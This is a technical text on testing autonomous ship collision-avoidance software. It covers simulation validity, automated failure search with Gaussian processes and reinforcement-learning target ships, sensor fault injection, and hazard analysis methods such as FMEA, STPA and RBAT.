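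Small errors in the ship model can change the result of a test. In the crossing example, if own ship turns four minutes before the collision would happen, it passes the other ship at a distance of 0.57 miles and meets a half-mile limit. If the real ship takes a minute longer than the model to respond, the distance is 0.42 miles and it fails. Shipyards usually carry out manoeuvring trials in calm, deep water, but a ship turns more widely in shallow water. A model that matches the trials may therefore still be wrong in a harbour approach, where many encounters happen.

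The American Bureau of Shipping's guidance notes use the term "validation domain" for the range of conditions in which a model has been compared with reality. Results become less certain when the intended use goes beyond that range. The notes list several kinds of comparison, from weaker ones, such as asking experts whether the simulated behaviour looks reasonable, to stronger ones, such as predicting what the real system will do and then measuring it.

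How much effort this deserves depends on how critical the simulation is. The American Bureau of Shipping offers a sample method that combines the consequences of a wrong decision with the influence of the simulation on that decision:

influence = 2a + 2 − b

Here a is 0 if the results are only informative, 1 if they lead to a recommendation that a person decides on, and 2 if the decision is automatic. The value of b ranges from 0 if there is no other evidence to 2 if there are ample data from a real system and credible results from another model. A total of 0 or 1 means low influence, 2 or 3 moderate, and 4 or more high.

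If a flag state decides whether to approve collision-avoidance software on the basis of simulations and a few sea trials, then a = 1 and b = 1, so the influence is 3, which is moderate. A wrong decision could lead to immediate danger, so the consequences are high, and this combination puts the simulation in the highest class of criticality. Ample trial data would lower the influence to 2, but the class would stay the same. A simulator that supports the approval of such software therefore needs the most rigorous checks, however many sea trials accompany it.

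In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network entirely in simulation and then ran it on a 17-ton unmanned vessel without further training. During training they randomly varied the ocean current and added small errors to the sensor data and commands. The network also received a history of recent observations, from which it could infer how the vessel was responding. In simulation it reached its goal in 93% of runs along a coastline and 90% of runs into a port.

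Cui and colleagues report that the real vessel reached its goals without a collision. They also tested two reduced versions at sea. The version trained without random variation steered in rapid oscillations, which they attribute to its having adapted too closely to the simulator's idealised motion. The version without a history of observations manoeuvred erratically and collided, though only virtually, because the coastline and fixed obstacles were simulated. The oscillating version is more instructive for a tester, because a simulator without currents and sensor errors may not reveal its weakness before the sea trial.

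The trial is evidence that transfer is possible, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Cui and colleagues show tracks for two scenarios without stating the number of runs, so n in the formula above is unknown. The vessel sailed at a fixed 10 knots with an operator on board who could take over, and the software got its information about the other real ships from AIS. Success meant reaching the goal safely, so the trial is not evidence of COLREG compliance.

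Testing a real ship among simulated traffic is also a useful intermediate step for verification. *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels* describes tests in which a collision-avoidance function on a physical vessel had to deal with simulated ships on a collision course. The tests revealed the function's limitations without endangering the crew. Such tests need no model of the real ship's hull, the wind or the steering delay, but a program still controls how the other ships behave.

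## Automated search for failures in simulation

Suppose a collision-avoidance program fails in one encounter out of 10,000. A tester who simulates 1,000 random encounters has a 90% chance of missing the failure. Falsification instead searches directly for a case in which the system breaks a stated requirement. A search program simulates an encounter, scores how close the ship came to breaking the requirement, and uses the score to pick the next encounter. The search program needs only the software's inputs and outputs, so it also works in a co-simulation of closed models.

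The target ships in such a search, which researchers often call "adversarial", create difficult traffic to test whether own ship manoeuvres correctly. They do not send false signals or attack computers, so the search is part of functional verification.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure, or the failure rate

Sitorus and colleagues distinguish falsification from two more ambitious aims. Most-likely-failure analysis searches for the most probable failure, so it needs a model of how likely each movement of the target ships is. Failure probability estimation predicts how often the system will fail, so it needs the same model and a way of adding up all the failures.

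Own ship might collide in the crossing encounter if the target suddenly turns 90 degrees to port, and also if the target slows down by two knots. Finding either collision completes a falsification. Ships slow down far more often than they turn sharply across another ship's bow, so the collision with the slowing target is more likely and more urgent to fix. The failure rate would include both collisions and every failure that nobody has found yet.

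A developer cannot read the failure rate off the results of a search, because the search picks difficult encounters on purpose. Statisticians correct for this with importance sampling, which multiplies each failure by a weight:

weight = probability of the encounter at sea / probability of the encounter in the search

Suppose the search makes the target turn late towards own ship in half of all runs, while one ship in 1,000 does so in real traffic. Each run with a late turn then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 40% of all runs end in a collision after such a turn, these collisions contribute 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.0008 to the failure rate, or 8 in 10,000 encounters. The accuracy of this result depends on the figure of one in 1,000, which somebody has to estimate from traffic data.

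### A statistical model picks the next encounter

Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, developed a search that can end in two ways. It either finds a failure or supports a claim, at a chosen level of confidence, that the software meets the requirement over a whole range of encounters. The procedure is roughly this:

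1. The tester chooses which parameters of the encounter may vary, such as the target's speed and bearing, and writes the requirement in signal temporal logic.
2. The program simulates some encounters and gives each its temporal-logic score, which is negative for a failure.
3. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores. This statistical model gives an estimated score and a standard deviation for every encounter that the program has not simulated. The standard deviation is small close to simulated encounters and grows with the distance from them.
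4. The program simulates an encounter with a low estimate or a high uncertainty, and updates the model with the result.
5. It repeats the previous step until a score is negative or until the model covers the whole range at the desired confidence.

A common way to weigh a low estimate against a high uncertainty is to subtract two standard deviations from the estimate and simulate the encounter with the lowest result. With invented figures in nautical miles:

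| Untested encounter | Estimated score | Standard deviation | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

The program simulates C next because a failure there is still plausible, even though B has the lower estimate. The search can stop once every pessimistic estimate in the range is above zero. Under the model, each untested encounter then has at most about a 2% chance of a negative score.

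Torben and colleagues tried the method on the collision-avoidance system of a small high-speed vessel. They wrote requirements that the vessel keep a safe distance, comply with COLREG and complete its mission. They report that the method completed verification in a feasible time and found failures that would be difficult to detect by hand or by brute force.

### What the confidence level assumes

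"Verification" here means something weaker than the mathematical proofs described earlier, because it depends on a statistical assumption that similar encounters have similar scores. A Gaussian process often expresses the similarity between the scores of two encounters a distance *d* apart as

similarity = exp(−*d*² / 2ℓ²)

The length ℓ determines how quickly the similarity fades. Suppose the program has simulated two crossings whose bearings differ by 5 degrees, and the model's standard deviation before any runs was 0.3 miles. For the bearing halfway between them, the standard deviation falls to 0.013 miles if ℓ is 10 degrees, but only to 0.23 miles if ℓ is 2 degrees. If both runs scored 0.2 miles and the model's mean before any runs was also 0.2, the pessimistic estimate for that bearing is 0.17 miles when ℓ is 10 degrees, and no more runs are needed there. When ℓ is 2 degrees, the estimate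 is −0.26 miles, and more runs are needed.

Programs usually estimate ℓ from the scores they already have. That works well if the score changes gradually everywhere, but collision-avoidance software can change its decisions abruptly. It may treat a target at one bearing as head-on and a target one degree away as crossing, and respond with a different manoeuvre. Pedersen and colleagues objected to the fixed Imazu encounters for much the same reason. A failure confined to one degree of bearing between two successful runs can go undetected even when the model's confidence is high.

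It can also be unclear whether the confidence level applies to each encounter separately or to the whole range of encounters at once. If it applies to each separately, a 2% chance of failure in each of 1,000 widely different encounters means about 20 expected failures. A claim about the whole range requires a stricter limit for each encounter. A flag state should ask the developer which of the two it calculated.

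The 3/n bound from the previous section does not need the smoothness assumption, but it requires randomly chosen encounters, which a guided search does not provide. A developer can get both kinds of evidence by finishing the search, fixing the failures it found and then testing the corrected software on a separate random sample of encounters.

### Target ships that learn to cause collisions

Adaptive stress testing sets test conditions during the run as well as before it. A learning agent observes the ships and repeatedly chooses a disturbance, such as a new course for a target ship. Over many runs, it learns which choices lead to failures. According to Sitorus and colleagues, one of the best-known applications was to a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

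In its usual form, the method combines falsification with the search for the most likely failure. The agent receives a reward if the run ends in a failure and a penalty that grows with the miss distance if it does not. At every step it also receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, and logarithms turn this product into a sum that the agent can receive step by step. Two turns with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 add −3.0 to the agent's total reward, and two with probabilities of 0.3 each add −2.4. If both pairs cause a collision, the agent learns to prefer the second, which is more probable.

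An early application to ships, by Hjelmeland and colleagues, let the agent set a target ship's accelerations at fixed intervals. The agent found collisions, but Sitorus and colleagues point out that a target controlled this closely may chase own ship in a way that no real vessel would. In an earlier version of their own method, the agent could choose only waypoints, and it found near-collisions but no collisions. In the new version the agent controls two target ships at once.

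Sitorus and colleagues took 100 traffic cases from DNV's Ship Traffic Generator, with own ship at 6 knots. After 250 seconds, the agent may start adding waypoints to each target ship's route, up to five per ship. It chooses a new waypoint only when the target comes within 300 metres of its current one, and each new leg may differ from the previous leg by at most 30 degrees. The reward favours courses that would intercept own ship and discourages abrupt changes between successive choices.

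The researchers chose the probabilities in this reward rather than deriving them from recorded traffic. They used a bell-shaped curve that makes small changes of angle more likely than large ones, so the search favours collisions with fairly smooth target tracks. This restriction is useful, but it does not identify the collisions most likely to happen at sea.

The system under test is also much simpler than a commercial product. When it detects a threat, it goes to half throttle and turns to starboard by a fixed angle. If both targets are threats, it responds to the one with the higher risk score and ignores the other until its next decision. Sitorus and colleagues already knew about this weakness and describe the starboard turn as a demonstration only. The collisions are therefore evidence about the search method, but tell us little about how well real products avoid other ships.

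### What a collision rate of 67% means

Sitorus and colleagues compared three learning algorithms. Recurrent PPO has a memory of earlier observations, which should help because a co-simulation of closed models exposes only part of what is happening. PPO is the same algorithm without memory, and SAC is a different one that reuses old experience. They trained each algorithm five times, with each run taking 10 million steps on 64 processor cores.

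| Algorithm | Cases with a collision, mean | Lowest and highest run | Mean training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 66.8% | 64% and 69% | 5.4 days |
| PPO | 65.2% | 58% and 71% | 6.0 days |
| SAC | 51.8% | 43% and 57% | 7.1 days |

PPO with memory was more consistent than plain PPO, but its average lead was only 1.6 percentage points, and plain PPO had the best single run. Five runs each are too few to establish that memory helps. The evidence that SAC does worse is stronger, since its best run found fewer collisions than the worst run of either other method.

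These percentages are the share of traffic cases in which an agent trying to cause a collision succeeded, not failure rates at sea. The researchers also scored the agents on the same 100 cases they used for training, so the figures do not show how well the agents would do in new traffic.

A comparison with random search is also missing. It would place the waypoints at random, within the same limits and with the same computing time, and count the collisions. It would also help to know how many of the 100 cases end in a collision if both targets stay on their original straight routes. Without these two numbers, nobody can tell how much of the 66.8% comes from the learning and how much from a weak system in difficult traffic. One advantage of a trained agent over a search that starts afresh each time is that it can produce an attempt for a new traffic case without another five days of computing.

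### The same search on a second version

Developers would like to reuse a trained agent whenever the software changes. Sitorus and colleagues tested this by changing the avoidance turn from starboard to port. An agent that had caused collisions in 68% of cases with the original version caused them in only 19% with the new one.

Most of the drop to 19% came from the agent's unfamiliarity with the new version, but a developer could easily misread it as a large safety improvement. After another 10 million training steps, split evenly between the two versions, the agent caused collisions in 55% of cases with either one. Training on both versions also made it less effective against the original than the specialist had been.

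Collisions found in earlier searches are worth keeping as regression tests, but a new version of the software can pass all of them simply by behaving differently from the version they were made for. A fair comparison of two versions needs a separate search for each, with the same amount of computing.

### Searching for awkward routes

A search can also test how well a vessel follows its route, with no other ships present. Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels*, looked for small changes to a planned route that make a vessel follow it badly. Their program, WPgen, searches for waypoints that stay close to the original ones but make the vessel's track between them as long as possible relative to the planned distance. These goals conflict, so the program produces a set of compromises, from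 tiny changes with a mild effect to larger changes with a strong one.

The study applied WPgen to simulated models of a tanker and two underwater vehicles, with 10,000 simulations per search and 30 repetitions. It also ran random search with the same number of simulations and tested three ways of choosing WPgen's starting routes.

| Vessel | Result against random search |
|---|---|
| Mariner (tanker) | All three variants clearly better |
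| Remus100 (underwater vehicle) | Two variants clearly better, one clearly worse |
| Nspauv (underwater vehicle) | No significant difference |

The variant that did worse than random search started only from slightly altered versions of the original route, so it probably explored too little. For one of the three vessels, the more elaborate method brought no measurable benefit. Nylænder and colleagues cannot yet explain why the results differ between vessels, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison for each new vessel.

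On the tanker, more than 80% of the legs in the best compromises were unstable, meaning that at least one of the vessel's angles kept oscillating. The tanker still reached every waypoint, while the underwater vehicles missed some. A collision-avoidance module changes the route in a similar way when it inserts a waypoint to pass behind another ship. If the autopilot then weaves, the ship may pass closer than the module planned.

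### Encounters from a generative model

In a search, the target ships move as its designers allow, which may not match how ships move in a given strait. In *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios*, Sun, Zhao and Fu (2026) instead learned the movements from a year of AIS data for part of the Singapore Strait. Dangerous encounters are rare in such data, so they generated new ones in two stages.

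They first trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each recorded track into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the track from that list. Changing the numbers slightly produces a new track that resembles the recorded ones. There were 3,404 recorded tracks, some of which were held back for checking and the rest used for training. The trained network then generated 1,000 new tracks for each of two opposing traffic flows.

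In the second stage, the program pairs each of 192 tracks from one flow with each of 192 from the other. It shifts one ship's timetable by up to five minutes either way in 30-second steps, which gives about 774,000 possible pairings. It keeps those that bring the ships within 0.05 nautical miles of each other and also meet limits on the predicted closest approach. For overtaking encounters, it pairs two tracks from the same flow.

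The generated tracks matched the spread and shape of real traffic better than those of ten other models on most measures. Sun and colleagues did not run any collision-avoidance system in the generated encounters, so it is still unknown whether these encounters reveal more faults than simpler test sets.

The limit of 0.05 miles is 93 metres, and the median ship in one of the flows is 183 metres long, so some of the "close but non-colliding" crossings might already involve contact. By default, the part of each scenario meant for testing collision avoidance starts 100 seconds before the closest approach. A ship at 6.5 knots covers about 330 metres in that time, so the scenario tests emergency manoeuvres unless the tester chooses a longer window, which the program allows. The network learned each track separately, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not fully capture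 how vessels interact. A generated ship may copy an evasive turn that a recorded ship made to avoid some third vessel, and like a ship in an AIS replay, it will not react to own ship.

### Feeding failures back into training

Müller and colleagues used falsification to improve a neural network during training. In every round, their program creates 16 encounters, each with one target ship, and runs up to 320 simulations per encounter to find target movements that make the network break a give-way rule. The results replace the oldest encounters in a pool of 1,024, and the network trains on encounters drawn from that pool. As the network improves, the search has to find new weaknesses.

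The target ship must obey the rules, so that any violation is caused by the network. It keeps its course and speed when it is the stand-on ship, and turns to starboard in a head-on meeting. Müller and colleagues limited the search to one target because a second could easily give own ship conflicting duties.

The study compared three search methods with ordinary training on random encounters, using ten trained networks for each. The ranges in the table cover the three search methods.

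| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Random encounters: obeyed the rule when it applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Random encounters: no violation, all runs | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Random encounters: reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Adversarial encounters: obeyed the rule when it applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

The comparison on adversarial encounters is the least fair, although its result looks the most impressive. The researchers drew these encounters from the pools used to train the falsification-driven networks, so those networks may already have been trained on some of them. The random encounters, if anything, favour ordinary training, but even in these the falsification-driven networks obeyed the rule more often when it applied.

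This improvement looks much smaller when every run is counted, as the second row of the table shows. After ordinary training, a give-way duty arose in only 21% of runs, and the rest counted as passes automatically. After training with falsification, the networks broke the rules less often per duty, but duties arose in 33 to 38% of runs, so the share of all runs with a violation fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%.

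The improvement also had a serious drawback, since the networks reached their goal in fewer than half of the random encounters. They made larger evasive turns, which is good seamanship up to a point. An owner would be unlikely to accept a ship that so often fails to arrive, so a developer would have to find a better balance between evasion and reaching the goal before using the method in a product.

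Even after this training, the networks broke the rule in about one in ten of the random encounters where it applied. Müller and colleagues suggest adding a safeguard like the verified layer of Krasowski and Althoff. For approval, the developer would also need a search program that was not used in training, because a network that has learned to withstand one program may still have weaknesses that another would find.

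### Whether any ship could have avoided the collision

A developer given a list of collisions has to decide which ones were caused by software faults. Some may be unavoidable with any software because the target ship approaches too fast or turns too late. Others may occur only if the target ship moves in a way no crew would choose.

Geometry gives a first check. A target at position **r** relative to own ship can intercept it at time t if the target's speed u is just enough to cover the distance from **r** to the point that own ship, with velocity **v**, will have reached by then:

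|**v**t − **r**| = ut

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in t:

(**v**·**v** − u²)t² − 2(**r**·**v**)t + **r**·**r** = 0

In the crossing example, **r** is (3, 3) and **v** is (0, 12), so the equation becomes (144 − u²)t² − 72t + 18 = 0. It has a real solution only if u is at least 8.5 knots. If own ship holds its steady course, a 6-knot target cannot reach it by any manoeuvre. At 12 knots the solution is the original collision after 15 minutes, and at 16 knots the target could reach own ship in 11.5 minutes.

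Sitorus and colleagues use a calculation of this kind in their reward. In two of the cases they describe, interception was infeasible and none of the three algorithms caused a collision. Such cases don't show that the avoidance system works, so a fair score would exclude them, which would raise the share of collisions among the remaining cases.

The study omits the opposite check, whether own ship could have escaped. A tester could replay each collision with the targets on the same tracks and try many manoeuvres for own ship, starting when it first had reason to act. If none of them avoids the collision, the case is not evidence for or against the software. If one does, the software may still not be at fault, because the tester chose the manoeuvre using the targets' future turns, which were not available to the software. A stricter comparison would put a different collision-avoidance program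 or an experienced officer in the same encounter without that information.

Own ship's speed also matters. The avoidance system that Sitorus and colleagues tested goes to half throttle when it detects a threat, which makes own ship easier to catch. Their settings allow overtaking targets to travel at up to twice own ship's speed, and the targets have no collision avoidance of their own. If a faster ship keeps steering for own ship, a collision may result from the difference in speed rather than from poor decisions.

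Müller and colleagues restrict the targets to lawful behaviour, which makes it much easier to assign blame. But such a search never tests what own ship does when the other ship fails to give way, and a proof that assumes a compliant target has the same gap. It seems sensible to run one search with lawful targets, where every violation by own ship counts as a fault, and another with unlawful ones, where a collision counts only if own ship had a realistic chance to avoid it.

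Testers have to judge how unlawfully the target ships may behave. Limiting course changes to 30 degrees per waypoint rules out the most extreme manoeuvres, but a fishing boat turning back to its nets can exceed that limit. A generative model could estimate how common a movement is in a particular strait. However, Sun and colleagues kept only the dominant traffic flows in their training data, so their model would assign a very low probability to a fishing boat's turn even in waters where it happens every day.

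### When a search finds nothing

Sitorus and colleagues cite a definition that counts a system as safe if a finite search finds no failure, but their own results give good reason not to rely on it. In one traffic case, recurrent PPO and SAC caused a collision and plain PPO did not. In another, both versions of PPO caused a collision and SAC did not. In a third, own ship was much faster than the targets, and only SAC found the large change of course that led to a collision. A developer using any one of these algorithms alone would have recorded a pass in at least one case where a collision was possible.

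The value of an unsuccessful search depends on how good the search is at finding mistakes. A developer can measure this by planting known mistakes in a copy of the software, such as a wrong turn for targets within a narrow range of bearings, and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 18 out of 20 but finds nothing in the real software, that is some evidence that the real software is free of mistakes, at least of a similar kind. If random search also finds 18, the developer can use that simpler method instead.

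The report to the flag state should also give the number of simulations, the range of each parameter and the limits on the targets' behaviour. Finding no failures in 200 simulations with one target in open water is a much weaker result than finding none in a million simulations with three targets near a coast.

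## Tests with faulty sensors, late data and lost links

Most of the simulations described so far gave the collision-avoidance software a correct and current list of the ships around it. In fault injection, a tester corrupts that list or disables part of the ship, then checks whether the ship still keeps clear of the others. Under the MASS Code, the developer proposes which faults to inject and how severe to make them. Many faults are caused by worn parts, bad weather, loose cables and programming mistakes rather than attackers.

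### A response and a number for each fault

Each fault in a test plan needs an expected response and a measurable pass criterion. The figures in this table are invented and apply to the crossing encounter with a half-mile limit.

| Fault | Example | Expected response | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Reported target positions scatter by 20 metres | Continue | Ship keeps half a mile in all of 1,000 runs |
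| Bias | A target's AIS position is one mile off | Alert; continue in a degraded state on radar | Alert within one minute; ship keeps half a mile |
| Missed detections | Radar misses a small boat on every other sweep | Continue | No gap in the boat's track longer than 10 seconds |
| False detections | Radar reports a wave as a ship | Continue | No turn towards a real ship; at most one needless turn a day |
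| Frozen or late messages | AIS reports arrive five minutes late | Alert; degraded state | Software stops treating the data as current within 30 seconds |
| Lost GNSS | No satellite position for ten minutes | Alert; degraded state, or fallback state if there is no other source of position | Calculated position stays within 0.1 miles of the true one |
| Lost shore link | No contact with the operator | Continue if the ship can navigate alone, otherwise fallback state | Correct response within one minute; ship completes any evasive turn |
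| Actuator failure | Rudder sticks at 10 degrees | Alert; fallback state | Alert within five seconds; ship keeps half a mile using engine or thrusters |
| Software crash | Collision-avoidance program stops during an encounter | Backup takes over, otherwise fallback state | Steering commands resume within 88 seconds |

The 88-second limit is calculated from the encounter. If own ship turns 60 degrees five minutes before the collision, it passes at 0.7 miles. Each minute of delay reduces that distance by 0.14 miles, so a delay of 88 seconds reduces it to half a mile. Developers can derive many other limits in the same way instead of picking round numbers.

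Some of these faults are obvious, such as when a GNSS receiver reports no position, but others produce data that look normal. Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2025), in *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*, warn that data can arrive on time, uncorrupted and within the expected range and still be wrong. The receiving software may not detect the error, and an operator who waits for an alarm will then miss it too. Faults of this kind deserve most of the testing effort.

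### How noise affects one avoidance program

Løvoll and colleagues ran their traffic simulator with inaccurate data to derive requirements for a ship's sensors. At each step, the simulator takes the true traffic situation, adds random errors to the target's position and smooths the result with a tracker. The avoidance program, a simplified version of a published algorithm, then compares possible manoeuvres and chooses one, which a simulated ferry carries out before the next step.

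The ship under test met one target ship on a straight course, either head-on or crossing, in calm open water. The errors followed a bell curve, and the researchers increased the standard deviation in steps and did 1,000 runs at each one. They recorded the closest distance between the ships and the number of course changes of more than 10 degrees.

| Measure | Head-on | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean closest distance without noise | 374 m | 358 m |
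| Mean closest distance with noise | About 365 m above 15 m of noise | About 330 m from 8 m of noise |
| Noise at which the distance visibly falls | 5 m | Low levels already have an effect |
| Mean course changes without noise | About 3 | About 7 |
| Effect of noise on course changes | Increase above 9 m of noise | Stronger increase than head-on |

The mean distance fell by about 8% in the crossing and about 2% in the head-on meeting, and distances varied more from run to run. Performance did not collapse at any noise level, and in the crossing the mean levelled off at about 330 metres.

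To derive a sensor requirement from such results, a developer first has to choose a minimum acceptable distance. If the mean had to stay above 350 metres, the head-on results would allow more than 15 metres of noise, but the crossing results would rule out 8 metres, so the crossing would determine the requirement. Løvoll and colleagues do not set a limit. With a limit of half a nautical mile (926 metres), this program's mean distance in the crossing example would be too short even with perfect data.

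The study provides less evidence about COLREG compliance. Løvoll and colleagues counted course changes because the rules favour a few obvious manoeuvres, and they call the 10-degree threshold somewhat arbitrary. Turning away and then back would make two changes, so seven in a crossing without noise is a poor result, which they attribute to a likely weakness in the algorithm. The count does not show whether the ship turned the right way or passed behind the target. The means also do not show the worst results in each set of 1,000 runs.

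The simulator can also add a constant bias, but the published results cover only random noise. Bias needs separate tests because a tracker can average out noise but not bias. Averaging 16 independent measurements reduces a random error of 20 metres to 5 metres but leaves a constant error of one mile unchanged.

### A target one mile out of place

In the crossing example, own ship heads north at 12 knots. The target is 3 miles east and 3 miles north of it and heads west at 12 knots, so the ships will collide after 15 minutes. A late message alone can make the software place the target one mile too far east. The target covers a mile in five minutes, so if a report spends five minutes in an overloaded queue, the position it gives is one mile east of where the target is now.

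The closest-point formulas from the original example now give:

**r** = (4, 3) and **w** = (−12, −12)

t_CPA = 84/288 hours = 17.5 minutes

relative position at that time = (4 − 3.5, 3 − 3.5) = (0.5, −0.5)

d_CPA ≈ 0.7 miles

According to this calculation, the target will pass behind own ship at 0.7 miles. As with the false GNSS position earlier, a program with a half-mile limit holds its course, and the ships collide while the display still shows the target a mile away to starboard.

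For an error of *e* miles to the east, the calculated distance is *e*/√2. The program therefore fails to turn once the error exceeds 0.71 miles, equivalent to a delay of about three and a half minutes. With a one-mile limit, the error would have to exceed 1.41 miles, so a larger passing distance also gives more protection against bad data.

The direction of the error also matters. If the reported position is a mile too far north-east, the calculated distance is still zero, and only the predicted collision time changes, to 18.5 minutes. The ship would turn, though perhaps too late. A tester who injects errors in only one direction could easily miss the dangerous direction.

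### What a radar cross-check would show

The delay in the AIS data does not affect the radar.

| Minutes from start | Radar | Delayed AIS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 miles, bearing 045° | 5.0 miles, bearing 053° |
| 5 | 2.8 miles, bearing 045° | 3.6 miles, bearing 056° |
| 10 | 1.4 miles, bearing 045° | 2.2 miles, bearing 063° |
| 15 | Collision | 1.0 mile, bearing 090° |

The radar bearing stays constant, which means risk of collision under Rule 7, while the AIS bearing moves steadily aft as if the ships would pass clear. The radar and AIS positions are a mile apart from the start. A radar bearing error of one degree would misplace the target by only 0.07 miles at that range, so comparing the positions could raise an alarm within the first few sweeps. But the alarm threshold should not be too tight, because a compass error of five degrees would shift the radar position by 0.37 miles and could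 set off false alarms.

Having both sensors does not help if the software combines them badly. Software often averages the two positions, giving more weight to the sensor with the smaller stated error. If it assumes an error of 10 metres for AIS and 100 metres for radar, AIS gets 99% of the weight. The combined position is then almost as wrong as the AIS position, and the ship still holds its course. In this encounter, the ship does so whenever AIS gets more than 71% of the weight. The software has to check whether the two positions are compatible before it averages them.

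If the two positions are not compatible, a cautious program acts on the more dangerous one. Here that is the radar position, so own ship turns. This causes an unnecessary turn whenever the more dangerous position is false, so the test should count these turns too.

### Choosing faults from a hazard analysis

Testers cannot inject every fault at every moment of every encounter, so they have to choose. The traditional method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list each component, the ways it can fail, the effects and how anyone would notice. Each entry is almost a test script already. For the steering gear, the failure might be a stuck rudder, the effect that the ship keeps turning, and the sign that the measured rudder angle no longer matches the command.

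Dugan and Skjetne (2023), in *Integration Test Procedures for a Collision Avoidance Decision Support System Using STPA*, explain that tests of redundancy and failure response typically come from FMEA, while the methods for deriving tests of integrated systems are ambiguous. For these they turn to systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from a harmful outcome and looks for control actions that could lead to it. Applied to the late AIS report, it would go like this:

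1. The hazard is another ship within half a mile.
2. The control structure shows that the planner orders turns on the basis of positions from the tracker.
3. An unsafe control action is that the planner orders no turn although a target from starboard is on a collision course.
4. One scenario that leads to it is that the tracker uses AIS reports that have waited in a queue.
5. The test is to delay AIS reports by one to ten minutes during a crossing.

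FMEA could miss this case because the queue, the tracker and the planner all work as designed. Engineers can also combine FMEA and STPA. The risk model in *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* starts with the software's failure modes, adds unsafe control actions and links them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and their probabilities.

The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which DNV developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), is a more specialised method for autonomous ships. According to EMSA, it is meant to help the authorities of EU member states analyse and approve preliminary designs. The MASS Code refers to both STPA and RBAT as possible risk assessment methods.

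RBAT combines eight guidewords for what can go wrong with a function and six types of cause, which gives 48 combinations per function. Kvinnesland and colleagues advise analysts to merge those that lead to the same scenario. For the order to turn in the crossing, some of the guidewords suggest these tests:

- **Not provided:** The program crashes before it orders the turn.
- **Too late:** Radar data arrive with a delay of one minute.
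- **Too little:** The program orders 20 degrees instead of 60.
- **Stops too soon:** The target disappears from the traffic picture during the turn, and own ship returns to its old course.
- **Not followed:** The autopilot is in a mode in which it rejects the order.

The standard method rates the severity of the worst outcome, how often the ship is exposed to the conditions for it, and how well the safeguards work. It does not estimate the probability of a software fault, which is very hard to determine. At the design stage, analysts accept or reject a safeguard on their own judgement. Under the MASS Code, the developer should then follow the test plan to verify that these safeguards are effective. Each safeguard that the analysis relies on should therefore have a test that injects the fault it is supposed to handle.

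In RBAT, analysts assessing a second safeguard have to assume that the first had no effect and that the original problem continues. The tester should therefore disable the first safeguard and leave the fault in place, rather than let that safeguard work for a while and then fail. Any hazard analysis contains only what its authors thought of, so it makes sense to reserve some test runs for faults at random moments.

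### Testing the real computer

A simulation on a desktop computer can show how the avoidance program responds to a wrong position, but not how long the ship's own computer takes to restart. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the tester connects the real controller, running its final software, to a simulator. The simulator sends the controller radar, AIS and GNSS signals in the same format as the real equipment, and a device or program between the two delays, freezes, corrupts or blocks selected messages.

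The tester can also cut the controller's power in the middle of a turn. Such tests are particularly useful for faults that Kvinnesland and colleagues describe, in which one part of a program can overwrite memory that another part needs, or use so much processing time that fault detection slows down or stops. Many computers have a watchdog, a circuit that restarts them when they stop responding, but it may not react to errors subtler than a complete crash. RBAT therefore treats fault detection inside the failed system as only a moderate safeguard.

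Hardware-in-the-loop tests run in real time, so 1,000 encounters of 20 minutes each take two weeks. Faster simulations are better for trying many noise levels, and the real hardware is better for testing crashes, restarts and network delays.

*The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Tornese and others that applied the method to autonomous collision avoidance. The 2025 paper also points out that the effects of a software update are hard to predict. A developer who automates the fault tests can repeat them after every update with little effort.

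### Faults that occur together

Ten different faults can combine into 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the result may also depend on which fault comes first. Developers who leave out combinations because they seem rare take a risk, since two faults can have the same cause. Suppose the radar fails on one voyage in 1,000 and the AIS receiver does too. If the failures are independent, both occur on one voyage in a million. But if the two share a power supply that fails on one voyage in 10,000, the ship loses both about 100 times as often.

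A fault tree is a diagram that shows such dependencies by breaking an accident down into combinations of causes, with probabilities for each. Lee, Theotokatos and colleagues (2023) used a quantitative fault tree for a ship's collision-avoidance system in *Risk-informed collision avoidance system design for maritime autonomous surface ships*. The accuracy of the result depends on how complete and correct the list of shared causes is.

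Kvinnesland and colleagues look for shared causes in common components and common surroundings, among other things. Two programs on the same controller will typically depend on each other, and a fire or a loss of cooling in one control room can disable several computers. A tester should therefore make the shared part fail. Cutting the power supply that the radar and the AIS receiver share can reveal connections missing from the drawings, which switching them off separately cannot do.

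Some runs should also start with a fault already present. *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (2025) covers ships in a degraded state. A ship that has lost one radar may still handle a normal crossing but no longer detect an error in the AIS data.

### Whether stopping is safe in traffic

A ship can't pull over to the roadside, where a stopped car is usually out of the way, and it needs a long distance to stop. If own ship in the crossing example slows evenly from 12 knots and stops after one mile, stopping takes ten minutes. If it starts slowing ten minutes before the collision would happen, the target passes a mile ahead. If it starts five minutes before, the ships pass only 0.23 miles apart, compared with 0.7 miles for a 60-degree turn at the same moment.

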